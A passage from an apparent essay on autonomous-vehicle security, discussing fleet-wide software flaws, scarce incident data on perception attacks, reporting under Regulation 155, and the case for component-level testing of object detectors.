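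If all ten groups have the same software flaw, the attacker can use it against each one, but the operator may notice the first break-in and protect the rest. The problem may be worse in freight. Automotive IQ's *Annex 5 Was Written for a Car* argues that when thousands of near-identical trucks have parts from the same suppliers, one weakness affects the whole fleet. Researchers could test containment by sending a harmless command to parked vehicles and measuring how many carry it out before the operator cuts the attacker off.

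### Reports of real incidents

Feasibility ratings need evidence about what attackers do, and there is very little. Public records list no injuries from perception attacks over 200 million miles. Even if investigators recognised every such attack, the true number of injuries could be as high as about three, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If they recognised only one attack in ten, it could be as high as 30. Engineers would therefore learn more from better detection than from additional miles without it, and they cannot use past miles to predict what attackers will do in future.

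The yearly reports under Regulation 155 help, but manufacturers do not have to publish them. A useful public report would cover what the vehicle sensed and did, whether anyone checked for interference, how many vehicles had the same weakness and how long the repair took. Investigators would need the raw sensor data, since a log that contains only the software's conclusions may show an empty road where a person was standing. Companies may fear that reports will damage their reputation or help attackers. Regulators could withhold technical details until a repair is in place but publish the outcome and the number of affected vehicles immediately.

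### The case for testing parts

Research on individual parts is still useful. A small team can test a detector on recorded images in days, without a vehicle or danger to the public. Manufacturers can run the same tests before a car exists, when changing a sensor or model is still cheap. Component-level tests are also easier for other teams to repeat. Shen and colleagues found public code for only about a fifth of the papers from security conferences, compared with more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences, and much of the difference probably comes from attacks that need special hardware.

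Early reassuring results can also be wrong. The 2017 result by Lu and colleagues seemed to show that standard detectors resisted attack, but within about a year researchers running inexpensive experiments had found stickers that fooled them. This was long before anyone tested the weakness on a complete driving system. The later attack that made a simulated car run stop signs built on the same methods.

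Researchers who study components could make their results much more useful, with little extra work, by reporting success at each distance instead of one average and giving the longest unbroken run of frames in which the detector failed. Others could then estimate whether a tracker would lose the object before the car had to brake, and select the few attacks that deserve an expensive test at traffic speed. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research on why some errors in a model never cause the vehicle to fail.
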